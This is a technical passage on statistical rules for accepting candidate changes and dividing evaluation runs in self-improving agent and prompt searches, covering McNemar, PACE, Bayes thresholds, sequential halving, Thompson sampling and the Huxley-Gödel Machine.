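Wu and colleagues tried their rule on a small numerical problem, choosing settings for a program that calculates integrals. A quick screen on eight tasks accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. Adding a confirmation test on new samples reduced this to zero, but it took about nine times as many evaluations and raised the final success rate only from 75.8% to 77.7%. Testing every change at the plain 5% level did just as well with slightly fewer evaluations.

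In principle, tasks can be reused safely if the proposer learns only whether each candidate was accepted and never sees the tasks or the scores. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) gives a formula for the remaining error. A loop with 20 decisions and at most five acceptances would need about 18,000 tasks to keep every measured gain within 5 points of its true value with 95% probability. Hamm and Zhang call such bounds loose, and smaller sets often work in practice, but without the guarantee.

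### A threshold based on typical proposals

McNemar and PACE use the same bar whether most proposals help or most do harm. A Bayes rule sets the bar from what is known about the proposer. Suppose that the true effects of its proposals follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, and that a measured gain x contains independent noise with standard deviation e. The expected true gain is then the posterior mean,

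m + h(x − m), where h is again s² / (s² + e²).

A rule that wants the largest expected improvement from this one decision should accept when the posterior mean is above zero. That requires h(x − m) > −m, or x > m − m/h. Since 1/h = 1 + e²/s², the two terms in m cancel and leave

x > −m × e² / s².

With m = −2 points, s = 3 and e = 5.8, the threshold is 2 × 33.6 / 9, or about 7.5 points. On 60 tasks, the candidate must pass at least five more than the incumbent. Greedy acceptance requires only one more, while McNemar's test requires eight more when the two agents' results differ on 12 tasks.

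The threshold depends strongly on all three numbers. Four times as many tasks would halve e and lower the threshold to 1.9 points. If s were 1 point instead of 3, almost none of the proposals would be improvements, and the threshold would be 67 points, which would reject practically everything. If m is zero, greedy acceptance is the best rule. If m is positive, the threshold is negative, which means accepting some candidates that scored lower than the incumbent.

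A loop may need different thresholds at different stages. For the smallest model on TREC, the earlier priors had m = +5.6 and s = 8.6 for first rewrites, and m = −9.4 and s = 7.1 for later ones. With 16 items and a fifth of the answers changing, e is about 11 points, so the threshold is −9 points for a first rewrite and +23 for a later one. Hu and Tang also require an accepted rewrite to score higher than the incumbent, which raises the first-rewrite threshold to zero.

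The rule accounts for only the next step and treats m and s as known. Estimating them requires a pilot run in which every candidate also gets a large test. Hu and Tang found that a pilot on the same task with a different model still helped, but with a pilot on a different task, the rule did no better than the ordinary McNemar test.

### Experiments in which strict rules did well

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that solve school math problems. In each round, a separate model proposed one change to the instruction, and the decision to accept or reject it used at most 40 tasks. Each accepted change was then checked on another 120 tasks that the rules had not used. A "false" change is one that brought no improvement on those 120 tasks, so the term covers harmless changes as well as harmful ones.

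In the controlled setting, ZayxShawn planted a very harmful sentence in the starting instruction, so removing it was a single large, known improvement. Over five runs per model, greedy acceptance accepted an average of three or more changes per run; 30% to 42% of them were false and 10% to 33% were harmful. PACE accepted one change per run, always the right one, and used about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop early.

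The final agents differed less than these error rates suggest. With the 1.5B model, both rules gained 57 points. With the 3B model, PACE gained 74 points and greedy acceptance 54, but the greedy results had a standard deviation of 30 points across runs, so the difference could be due to chance. An ordinary paired test on a fixed number of tasks matched PACE's gains with both models.

ZayxShawn also tried a setting with no planted improvement, in which the model's answers varied at random. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were false. Under it, the weakest model lost 4.9 points. PACE made less than one change per run and stayed at the starting level.

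Tran and colleagues saw a similar contrast between greedy acceptance and the McNemar test when most proposals were harmful. The agent ended up worse in 9 of 17 runs with greedy acceptance and in none of 17 with the test.

### Whole runs in which greedy acceptance held up

Hu and Tang got a different result from their preregistered loops. These are the average held-out gains with 16 search items, in percentage points over eight runs:

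| Model and task | Greedy | McNemar | Select-then-confirm | Bayes rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

No rule reliably beat greedy acceptance. The McNemar test lost about 7 and 12 points on TREC, most of the available gain. Over all four rows, select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance and the Bayes rule 2.1 points below, with standard errors of a little over 1 point. The Bayes rule did worst on GSM8K, where its estimates of m and s came from a single pilot run.

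With 64 items, the McNemar test still trailed on TREC by 4 and 6 points. It was ahead on GSM8K, with a gain of 2.7 points against a loss of 1.1, but that difference is about as large as its uncertainty.

The preregistered runs did not include PACE. In smaller exploratory runs with three repeats, Hu and Tang used a related betting test that adjusts its bets as it goes. It accepted no changes with 16 items. On TREC with 64 items, it gained 16.0 points with the 1.5B model and 5.9 with the 7B model, while greedy acceptance gained 17.8 and 15.4.

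The strict rules had looked better in Hu and Tang's simulations of single decisions on fresh items. These are the average changes in held-out accuracy per decision, in points:

| Rule | 16 items | 128 items |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −0.47 | +0.50 |
| McNemar, 5% level | +0.06 | +0.49 |
| PACE | +0.02 | +0.43 |
| Select-then-confirm | +0.06 | +0.55 |
| Bayes rule | +0.28 | +0.66 |

With 16 items, the strict rules did better mostly because they rarely changed anything. The Bayes rule accepted a candidate in only 8% of decisions, yet 59% of its changes were harmful, about the same share as for greedy acceptance. In a real loop that reuses items, lock-in may already stop greedy acceptance from making many later mistakes, so a strict rule would have fewer to prevent.

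### How both results can hold

Much of the disagreement is due to differences in the size of the available improvements. ZayxShawn's planted improvement raised the 1.5B model's score by 57 points, or about 23 of the 40 tasks, and any reasonable rule would accept it. The other proposals would have improved scores very little, so rejecting them all made almost no difference.

Each improvement was smaller on TREC. In Hu and Tang's pilot runs, a first rewrite raised accuracy by 5 to 7 points on average, or about one extra correct answer out of 16. The McNemar test needs at least five wins and no losses to accept a change. In 16 TREC runs with 16 items, it accepted three changes, none of them harmful, while greedy acceptance made 41, seven of them harmful. The other 34 appear to have been real improvements, and they raised accuracy far more than the seven harmful changes lowered it.

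ZayxShawn's own results show the same trade-off. With a milder planted fault, worth about 18 points, greedy acceptance gained 18 points and PACE gained 14, but 17% of the changes accepted by the greedy rule were harmful. ZayxShawn advises against PACE when the likely gains are tiny and missing one is worse than accepting a bad change.

A high share of false changes may be less harmful than it sounds. Wu and colleagues compared their strict error budget with a plain 5% test in four simulated settings. Nearly all the errors that the budget prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect, and runs with the budget ended with lower performance.

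Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compared the rules over whole runs with newer models and larger search sets. The proposer could change an agent's reasoning steps, memory and workflow over 30 rounds, with 200 validation examples. Besides HotpotQA, the benchmarks were DROP, which also tests question answering, and APPS, which tests programming. The held-out gains, in percentage points over five runs, were:

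| Benchmark and model | Greedy | PACE | TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7.9 | 10.2 | 11.6 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen-3.8-Flash | 20.7 | 26.4 | 27.7 |
| DROP, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.2 | 29.7 | 31.5 |
| DROP, Qwen-3.8-Flash | 15.2 | 13.2 | 17.2 |
| APPS, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.9 | 28.7 | 34.6 |
| APPS, Qwen-3.8-Flash | 28.0 | 26.2 | 26.5 |

PACE beat greedy acceptance on HotpotQA and trailed it on the other two benchmarks. Between 35% and 65% of the changes greedy acceptance made brought no improvement, while PACE made almost no such changes. But PACE accepted only 4% to 16% of the real improvements among the candidates, compared with 38% to 60% for greedy acceptance. Two versions of the rule by Wu and colleagues accepted three changes in all their runs combined.

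TRUST, the new rule by Gao and colleagues, also uses a betting test, but it only requires evidence that the candidate is less than 10 points worse than the incumbent, not that it is better. It also limits the expected share of bad changes among the accepted ones, so each acceptance loosens the next test. TRUST had the highest average gain, at 24.8 points against 23.6 for greedy acceptance and 22.4 for PACE, but the lead is small enough to be luck. Its formal guarantee is weak, since up to 30% of accepted changes may lose 10 points or more. In practice, fewer than 3% of accepted changes failed to improve the agent.

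A strict rule also had drawbacks in a test by Tran and colleagues on 320 tasks with tool-using agents. The McNemar test accepted no harmful edits but finished slightly below the existing rule, at 25.9% against 26.6% in one setting and 27.0% against 28.1% in the other. In the second setting it also used twice as many task runs.

A modest margin may be a reasonable compromise late in a search. Hamm and Zhang started from an instruction that an earlier search had already improved, then ran 100 more decisions on 300 fresh items each. With no margin, 54 of 120 accepted changes brought no gain, and the average score rose by 3.7 points. A margin of one standard error reduced the accepted changes to 39, of which nine brought no gain, and the average score rose by 3.4 points. Doubling the margin reduced the rise to 1.3 points.

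All of these rules compare average scores, which can hide a large loss on one kind of task. In another experiment by Hamm and Zhang, greedy acceptance raised the average over six kinds of math puzzle by 44 points, but in 7 of 15 runs the score on one kind fell more than 20 points below its starting level at some stage. A rule that also rejected any candidate scoring over 5 points below the starting level on any kind of puzzle prevented this in all 15 runs, and the average still rose by 37 points. The rule has to compare each candidate with the starting variant, because a rule that allows a 5-point loss against each new incumbent can allow the same loss again at every change.

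## Dividing a fixed number of task runs among variants

An acceptance rule compares a candidate with an incumbent, but a search that has produced a batch of variants must also decide how many task runs to give each one. In the running example, the search divides 4,800 runs evenly among 80 variants. The search could instead test fewer variants more thoroughly, or start with all 80 and give more runs to the promising ones as results come in.

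### Many variants or many runs each

Suppose a search tests K variants n times each and returns the top scorer. If each variant attempts its own tasks, the winner's expected true success rate exceeds the average variant's by

s × k(K) × √(n / (n + 95)),

where s is again the 5-point spread of true success rates and k(K) the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. More variants raise k(K), but each then gets fewer runs, which lowers the square root. If all variants attempt the same tasks and any two get different results on a fifth of them, 40 replaces 95 in the formula. With 4,800 runs in total, the expected gains in percentage points are:

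| Variants | Runs each | Gain, separate tasks | Gain, same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 960 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 480 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 240 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| 40 | 120 | 8.1 | 9.4 |
| 80 | 60 | 7.6 | 9.4 |
| 160 | 30 | 6.5 | 8.7 |
| 480 | 10 | 4.7 | 6.8 |

Testing only 40 of the 80 variants, with twice as many runs each, would select a slightly better agent on average if the variants had separate tasks, and would make no difference if they shared tasks. The gain changes by less than a point between 20 and 80 variants, so the number of variants doesn't need to be chosen precisely. Testing 480 variants ten times each is clearly worse.

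The best number of variants also depends on how much they differ. If the spread were 10 points instead of 5, about 80 variants would be best even with separate tasks, because larger differences take fewer runs to detect.

### Sequential halving

Dividing runs evenly gives variants that have done badly from the start as many runs as the leaders. Sequential halving, introduced in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013), avoids this. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, where each pull of an arm reveals a little about one machine. In an agent search, each variant is an arm and each task run is a pull.

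The method divides the budget equally among several rounds. In each round, all remaining variants get the same number of runs, and then the worse half drops out. *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm without Performance Degradation* (2024) gives the number of runs per variant in a round as

T / (R × number of variants left), rounded down,

where T is the total budget and R is the number of rounds, log₂ K rounded up. For 80 variants, R is 7, so each round has about 686 runs:

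| Round | Variants left | New runs each | Total runs each so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 40 | 17 | 25 |
| 3 | 20 | 34 | 59 |
| 4 | 10 | 68 | 127 |
| 5 | 5 | 137 | 264 |
| 6 | 3 | 228 | 492 |
| 7 | 2 | 342 | 834 |

The last two variants can share the 67 runs left over from rounding. The running totals follow *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015), where variants keep their results from earlier rounds.

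An approximate calculation for separate tasks gives the surviving variant an expected true success rate of about 50%, compared with 47.6% under an even division. The best of the 80 variants typically has a true rate near 52%. The survivor's score is also only about 1 point too high, instead of 12, because an average over more than 800 runs has little noise.

The first cut is the most likely to eliminate a good variant. After 8 runs, a variant's score has a standard error of 17 points, and the best of the 80 variants is among the half dropped about one time in four. Giving every variant the same 8 tasks reduces this to about one time in seven.

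These figures assume a new task for every run. If the search set has only 60 tasks, the survivors have attempted nearly all of them after three rounds and must repeat tasks from the fourth round on. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified would run out in the seventh round. Repeating tasks still helps to separate two similar variants, but it does not correct error from the choice of tasks, so the winner's score would be less accurate than one based on 834 different tasks.

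Sequential halving also requires a budget fixed in advance. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* describes how to avoid this requirement by starting with a small budget and doubling it until the result is good enough.

### Finding the best variant or scoring well along the way

Many well-known methods for bandit problems try to collect as many successes as possible during testing. *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, 2010) uses two examples to contrast this goal with choosing the best option when testing ends. In a trial with severely ill patients, every patient who gets the worse treatment is a loss, so the trial should favour the treatment that looks better while it is still collecting data. A cosmetics company tests its products before selling them, so it cares about the quality of the product it finally sells.

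A failed task run during an agent search does no harm beyond its cost, so the search should allocate runs where they most help the final choice of variant.

A confidence-bound rule always tests the variant with the highest value of

score + √(a / n),

where n is the number of runs the variant has had and a controls how much the rule favours variants with few runs. The classic version, UCB1, sets a to twice the natural logarithm of the total number of runs so far. As the budget grows, UCB1 puts nearly all its runs on the apparent leader. This collects many successes, but the leader's rivals get too few runs to show whether one of them is better. Audibert and colleagues therefore make a grow in proportion to the budget. The chance of missing the best variant then shrinks exponentially as the budget grows, but the right value of a depends on the true differences between variants, which nobody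 knows beforehand. Their other method, Successive Rejects, needs no such setting. It works like sequential halving but drops one variant at a time.

With a budget as small as the one in the running example, UCB1 has the opposite fault. After 4,800 runs, a is about 17, so a variant with 60 runs gets a bonus of 53 points, far larger than the differences between variants. An average variant would end up with about 58 runs and the best one with fewer than 100, so the rule would hardly improve on an even division.

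Thompson sampling draws one random value from the posterior distribution of each variant's true success rate, then tests the variant with the highest draw. In the earlier comparison, the variant that passed 36 of 60 runs had a 68% chance of being better than the one that passed 9 of 10. If only these two were left, Thompson sampling would have a 68% chance of testing the first one next.

Thompson sampling also gives too many runs to a clear leader. A variant with a 95% chance of being the best gets 95% of the runs, although testing its rivals more would be more useful. One remedy is to keep drawing until a different variant comes out on top, and to test that challenger about half the time. *An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration* (2025) mentions earlier work that used Thompson sampling to pick challengers this way.

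No rule can reliably find the best of 80 similar variants with 4,800 runs. Audibert and colleagues show that the number of runs required is roughly the sum, over all the other variants, of

1 / Δ²,

where Δ is how far a variant's true success rate lies below the best one's. In a typical batch like the example, the sum is about 12,000, and the closest rival alone contributes nearly a quarter of it. That rival is usually only about 2 points worse, so choosing it by mistake costs little. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) accordingly analyses how often sequential halving returns a variant within a set distance of the best, which is closer to what a search needs.

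### Races and close rivals

A race runs the variants on the same tasks in the same order and drops a variant as soon as there is strong enough evidence that it is worse than the leader, instead of at fixed points. The program irace tunes the settings of other software this way. According to Audibert and colleagues, a race is designed to reach a chosen level of confidence with as few runs as possible, whereas sequential halving is designed to make the best choice with a fixed number of runs.

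Suppose any two variants get different results on a fifth of the tasks, and a variant drops out when it trails the leader by two standard errors. A variant that is truly 12 points worse than the leader will typically last for about 56 tasks, one that is 5 points worse for about 320, and one that is 2 points worse for about 2,000. A race therefore takes far more runs when several good variants are close together than when a few stand out, so an agent search also needs a limit on the total number of runs.

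Two standard errors would also be too small a gap for dropping a variant. The race repeatedly compares dozens of variants with the leader, and luck has probably raised the leader's score, so many good variants would drop out because of one bad stretch.

Optimal computing budget allocation, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2000 for choosing among simulated designs, calculates how to divide the runs from the current scores. Each variant other than the leader gets runs in proportion to

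(σ / δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of one run's result and δ is the variant's distance behind the leader. When σ is the same for all variants, the leader gets the square root of the sum of the squares of the other variants' runs.

Suppose the leader's three rivals are 2, 5 and 10 points behind. Out of 1,000 runs, the leader gets 458 and the rivals get 452, 72 and 18, respectively, so 91% of the runs go to the two variants that are hardest to tell apart.

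The rule uses measured distances, which are unreliable early on. A good variant with an unlucky start looks far behind and gets few chances to recover, so the method begins with an equal number of runs for every variant, then adds runs in small batches and recalculates the shares after each batch. The formula is also designed to identify the single best variant. In the example, it uses 91% of the runs to make a choice that can improve the final agent by about 2 points.

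Variants with noisier results need more runs for their averages to be equally precise. *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) extends sequential halving to variants whose results differ in variance. With pass/fail results, unequal noise matters only when success rates differ greatly. The variance of one run is 0.24 at a success rate of 40% and 0.25 at 52%, but only 0.05 at 95%.

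### Results with prompts and agents

*Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used sequential halving to choose among prompts. For each task, a language model wrote 30 prompts, and the selection method had 150 runs, an average of five per prompt. With 150 runs and 30 prompts, sequential halving has five rounds, and the first round tests each prompt only once before dropping half of them.

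Even so, on 12 selected tasks, the prompts it chose were on average 15% more accurate in relative terms than those from an even division, with both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They were 5% to 6% more accurate than those from UCB1. The advantage over an even division shrank as the budget grew, and with 30 runs per prompt, all the methods Shi and colleagues tried did about equally well.

Those prompts probably differed much more than agent variants do late in a search. Shi and colleagues had left out tasks on which every prompt did very well or very badly. In the running example, luck would still account for 76% of the variance in scores with 30 runs per variant, so adaptive testing should remain useful with larger budgets.

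They also tried 150 prompts with only 100 runs, too few to test each prompt once. Their methods for this case assume that similar wording leads to similar accuracy. One groups the prompts by a numerical representation of their text, finds the best group, and then tests prompts within it. The other trains a small model to predict the accuracy of untested prompts. Both beat two earlier methods that also used the text. Agent variants share much of their code, so a search could pool results in a similar way. But two nearly identical programs can behave very differently if one contains a bug.

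Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, tested budget division by running full searches over agents. Each search had 80 proposals and 300 search tasks. The agents ran on Qwen3.5-9B and attempted four benchmarks, including the question-answering sets HotpotQA and DROP.

The EvalAlloc method tests the first ten working variants on all 300 tasks. It then picks the 54 tasks on which those variants' results differed most. Each later variant attempts these 54 tasks and six others, and a statistical model predicts the variant's results on the rest.

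After the search, EvalAlloc chooses the final agent with a form of sequential halving. All variants first attempt a shared list of 30 tasks, and the best 30 variants continue. The list then grows to 60, 120 and 300 tasks, while the number of variants kept falls to 15, 8 and 1. Results from the search count toward these tests, so no variant repeats a task.

Luo and colleagues compared EvalAlloc with several simpler plans in two search programs, ShinkaEvolve and AdaEvolve. The table shows scores on separate test tasks, averaged over four benchmarks with three runs each. Cost is the number of task runs used, as a share of the number needed to test every proposal on all 300 tasks.

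| Testing plan | ShinkaEvolve score | Cost | AdaEvolve score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No testing, return the last working variant | 50.4% | 0% | 59.1% | 0% |
| Halving after the search only | 67.8% | 22% | 64.0% | 23% |
| Random half of the tasks for each variant | 69.1% | 42% | 68.9% | 49% |
| 20% of the tasks, then all for top scorers | 69.5% | 47% | 70.1% | 56% |
| All tasks for every variant | 69.7% | 84% | 70.9% | 99% |
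| EvalAlloc | 70.8% | 44% | 72.3% | 46% |

EvalAlloc did about as well as full testing with about half the runs. Its lead of just over 1 point in each program is smaller than the standard error, so it may not be real. Adding a halving stage to a search that had received no scores made a much larger difference, 17 points in ShinkaEvolve and 5 in AdaEvolve. Those searches had produced some good variants, and modest testing at the end was enough to find them.

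In another experiment, Luo and colleagues replayed finished searches in which every variant had attempted all 300 tasks, and tested how well 60 results would have ranked them. When each variant had its own random tasks, the method ordered 63% of pairs with full scores within 3 points of each other the same way as the full scores did. Shared random tasks raised this to 65%, and shared informative tasks to 73%. These percentages probably overstate how often the truly better variant ranked higher, because the full scores are also affected by luck and include the same 60 results.

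Saving runs does not always save the same share of money. In ShinkaEvolve, EvalAlloc used 52% as many runs as full testing but 65% as many tokens. Better variants tended to use more tokens per task, and the informative tasks were slightly longer than average.

### Staged testing

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses fixed stages instead of halving. On SWE-bench, each new variant first attempts 10 tasks, which check whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. A variant that passes more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive then attempts another 140, for a total of 200.

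Only 51% of the variants could still edit code, so stopping the others after the first stage of 10 tasks saved nearly 2,000 runs, or about $11,000 at the earlier price. Ten tasks are enough to detect a variant that cannot edit files, because it fails every task.

A small test is much less reliable at separating good variants from average ones. On Polyglot, a variant must pass at least five of the first 10 tasks (more than 40%) before it attempts the larger set. The best agent from that search later solved 30.7% of the full benchmark. A variant with that true success rate would pass five or more of 10 random tasks only 16% of the time.

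A lower threshold would have suited these agents better. If the gate required only two passes, a variant with a true success rate of 30.7% would get through 86% of the time, while a variant no better than the starting agent, at 14.2%, would get through only 43% of the time. In the actual search, all variants attempted the same 10 tasks, so the gate was easier to pass if those tasks happened to be easy. A variant that fails the gate can stay in the archive, but its low score makes it less likely to become a parent.

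The 40% requirement on SWE-bench is less severe because it uses 60 tasks. A variant with a true success rate of 50% misses it about 8% of the time, and one with 45% misses it about a quarter of the time. Ranking in the top two is harder than meeting this requirement. If all 80 variants in the running example had attempted 60 tasks each, the truly best one would score in the top two only about a quarter of the time.

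Further testing can also lower a variant's rank when the search ranks by raw score. Suppose a variant with a true success rate of 47% passes 33 of its first 60 tasks (55%) and is then tested on 140 more. It will pass about 66 of those, and its overall score will fall to about 49%. A variant that scored 53% on 60 tasks and got no further testing now ranks higher, even though it may have been just as lucky.

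The mix of tasks also changes between stages. In the lists that Zhang and colleagues published, the first 10 tasks all come from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The next 50 are half from Django and half from Sphinx, which generates documentation. The last 140 include none from Sphinx. A variant that is good at fixing Sphinx would therefore lose that advantage in the last stage, even if its luck didn't change.

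*DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) searches for Terminal-Bench 2.1 agents in stages. It first screens each variant with three runs per task on a changing subset of the 89 tasks. The variant must then do well with five runs on every task, a total of 445 runs, before it can influence the search. Scores from different subsets are not comparable, so *DarwinX* ranks variants by adding up the measured gains along each line of descent. Because every gain in that sum had to pass a screen, the sum also accumulates good luck unless the later test corrects it.

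Their results on another benchmark, TerminalWorld, show that screening scores can be far from held-out results. The score on the training subset rose from 50.5% to 100%, but on 41 held-out tasks, the evolved agent solved 28 and the original agent 25.

### Why dropped variants look worse than they are

Adaptive testing makes most variants' scores too low on average. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* for any rule that meets two conditions. First, a better score must never make the rule less likely to test a variant again. Second, when the rule does not choose a variant, that variant's results must not affect which of the others it chooses. Confidence-bound rules, Thompson sampling and the greedy rule of always testing the current top scorer all meet both conditions.

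The bias arises because early results determine which variants get more runs. A variant that starts with lucky passes gets more runs, which pull its score back toward its true success rate, but a variant that starts with unlucky failures gets no more runs, so its score stays too low.

Nie and colleagues give a small example that can be worked out by hand. Two variants get one run each, and a third run goes to the one that did better, or to variant A if they tie. Suppose both have a true success rate of 40%. There are three possibilities for variant A:

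- It passes its first run (probability 0.4) and gets another. Its average score is then (1 + 0.4) / 2, or 70%.
- Both variants fail (probability 0.36), and A gets the third run. Its average score is then (0 + 0.4) / 2, or 20%.
- A fails and the other variant passes (probability 0.24). A gets no more runs and its score stays at 0%.

The average over the three is 35.2% (0.4 × 70% + 0.36 × 20%), which is 4.8 points too low. The other variant loses ties, and its average is 7.2 points too low.

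*On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) shows that sequential halving has the same effect, both on each variant's score overall and on its score in searches it does not win. In the running example, the 40 variants dropped after the first round score about 26% on average, but their true success rates average about 39%. The 40 that stay score about 54% on average, with a true average of 41%. After 17 more runs each, the remaining variants' average score falls to about 45%, while the dropped variants' scores stay 13 points too low.

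This downward bias is compatible with the winner's curse, which concerns whichever variant ranks first. The downward bias applies to a variant named before testing begins and is an average over all possible searches, including those where the variant does well and those where it does badly.

The bias causes little trouble if the search only needs to return one agent. It matters when someone uses the archive for other purposes, such as estimating how good a proposer's variants are or deciding which kinds of edit tend to fail. Averaging all 80 final scores would make the proposer look worse than it is. Averaging only the first-round results avoids this, because every variant had the same 8 runs whatever its score.

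The choice of rule also affects how long the bias lasts. In simulations by Nie and colleagues, the best option's score soon became accurate under a confidence-bound rule, which kept returning to options with few runs. Under the greedy rule, the score stayed too low because the rule sometimes dropped the best option after a few bad results and never tested it again.

Nie and colleagues also developed a correction that models how the rule chose what to test, and compared it with setting aside separate data. For pass/fail results, the beta shrinkage formula is simpler if the prior is roughly right. It uses only the number of passes and runs, so the posterior doesn't depend on why testing stopped. A variant that passed 2 of 8 runs before being dropped scored 25%, but its posterior mean is (38 + 2) / (95 + 8), or 39%.

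## Choosing between testing old variants and making new ones

The methods for dividing task runs start with a fixed set of variants. A tree search adds variants as it goes, so at each step it can either test an existing variant or create a new one. Testing an existing variant makes its score less noisy. A new variant might be better than all the others, but it starts with no results.

The Darwin Gödel Machine follows a fixed order, testing each new variant as soon as it has created it. Wang and colleagues object that a new variant can fail nine tasks in a row and still receive more tests, while an older variant with some successes receives none. Their Huxley-Gödel Machine, published at the ICLR 2026 conference, decides after every task run whether to test an existing variant or create a new one.

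### When to add a variant

The rule for adding variants compares two counts. If N is the number of task runs so far and m is the number of variants, the search creates a new variant whenever

N^0.6 ≥ m,

and otherwise runs one more test. The rule comes from research on bandit problems with an unlimited supply of slot machines, where a player can always try a new one. It fixes how fast the tree grows:

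| Task runs so far | Variants | Average runs per variant |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24 | 8 |
| 800 | 55 | 15 |
| 4,800 | 162 | 30 |
| 8,000 | 220 | 36 |

Ten times as many runs produce about four times as many variants, with 2.5 times as many runs each. The search adds a new variant about every 8 runs around the tenth variant and about every 23 runs around the fiftieth.

Under the rule, a search with the running example's 4,800 runs would create twice as many variants as the example's 80. If the search divided its runs evenly among unrelated variants, 40 to 80 would be better. But a tree search can also benefit from creating more variants because good edits can build on one another over several generations.

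### Which variant to test and which to edit

To choose a variant to test, the search uses Thompson sampling with draws from

Beta(τ(1 + passes), τ(1 + failures)),

where τ is the total budget divided by the budget that remains. This factor starts at 1, reaches 2 halfway through, and reaches 10 when a tenth of the budget is left. A variant that has passed 6 of 10 tasks gets draws with a standard deviation of 14 points at the start and 4.5 points when τ is 10. Late in the search, the draws therefore nearly always favour the variants with the best records so far.

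To choose a variant to edit, the search makes the same kind of draw but uses the pooled results of the variant's clade (the variant and all its descendants) instead of the variant's own results. Suppose a variant passed 5 of 15 tasks and its four children together passed 33 of 60. The Darwin Gödel Machine would rate this variant at 33% and further lower its chance of being chosen because it has four children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would use the pooled result of 38 passes in 75 runs, or 51%, and be much more likely to edit the variant again.

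The search draws tasks at random for each variant, so two variants may face very different tasks. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) criticises this because a variant can score well by drawing easy tasks. If two variants have true success rates of 40% and 15 runs each, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 18 points on separate tasks. If they shared the same tasks, and one succeeded where the other failed on a fifth of them, the standard error would be about 12 points.

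Running many tests in parallel temporarily inflates a variant's score, because easy tasks tend to finish sooner and make up most of its first results. Wang and colleagues saw many variants succeed on their first ten finished tasks, after which their scores fell quickly. They barely noticed the effect after 50 results. Most variants in an 800-run search never get that many results, but their scores are free of this bias once all their pending runs have finished.

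### The final choice and a misprint

When the budget runs out, the search returns the variant whose posterior has the highest first percentile, starting from a uniform prior. This is the low-quantile ranking described earlier, but the paper's formula does not match it. The printed rule is to maximise

I_ε(1 + passes, 1 + failures),

where I is the regularized incomplete beta function. This function gives the probability that the true success rate is below ε. With ε = 0.01, a variant that failed all of 10 tasks gets a value of about 0.10, and one that passed all 10 gets almost exactly zero. Maximising it would return the worst variant. The paper sets ε to 1, and if that means 1 instead of 1%, every variant gets the same value.

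The text describes the inverse of this function, the success rate x at which I_x equals 0.01. The appendix pseudocode repeats the misprint. The experiments presumably used this percentile, since the printed formula could have found good agents only by chance.

Even the correct version can favour a variant with few runs, because the prior is uniform. Thompson sampling reduces this risk, since it is very likely to retest a variant with a perfect record. The risk is greatest for variants whose lucky results come just before the budget runs out.

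### What pooling gains and costs

Pooling helps mainly by reducing noise. At a success rate of 40%, a score from 15 runs has a standard error of 12.6 points. Pooling ten related variants with 15 runs each gives a score from 150 runs, with a standard error of 4 points. Pooling also spreads the runs over more tasks, which reduces the effect of drawing easy tasks by chance.

Pooling gives precise estimates for old branches but leaves the newest variants as uncertain as before, because they have no descendants. The starting variant benefits most, because its clade is the whole tree.

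Pooling also estimates something different from what the search is looking for. Wang and colleagues define a variant's potential, which they call clade-metaproductivity, as the expected true success rate of the variant that the search would finally choose from its clade. If that choice is perfect, the potential is

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)],

where the maximum runs over all variants a′ in the clade of a when the search ends, and U is the true success rate. The pooled score is an average, but the definition asks for the best.

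Suppose one clade has ten variants with true success rates of 45%, and another has nine at 35% and one at 60%. If every variant is tested equally, the pooled scores average 45% and 37.5%, so the clade with the best agent looks worse. Wang and colleagues rely on Thompson sampling to correct this. It gives more runs to strong variants, which moves the pooled score toward their success rates. The 60% variant would need more than 40% of its clade's runs to raise the expected pooled score above 45%. That variant is also the root of a smaller clade, so it can become a parent based on its own results.

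Relatives can also differ in ways that make one's results a poor guide to another's. A grandchild may succeed because of an edit that its grandparent lacks, and another edit of the grandparent may not reproduce that success. The formula still counts the grandchild's passes as the grandparent's own.

Wang and colleagues prove that knowing clade-metaproductivity exactly would be enough to implement a Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Their proof assumes that only the final agent matters, tests are repeatable, proofs use no resources, and every edit uses the same amount. The proof supports clade-metaproductivity as a goal but does not address how well a pooled score estimates it.

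### Why maximum scores mislead in a tree

A search could follow the definition more closely by giving each variant the highest score among its descendants. The winner's curse would then grow at every level up the tree, because each parent's score would be the highest of its children's.

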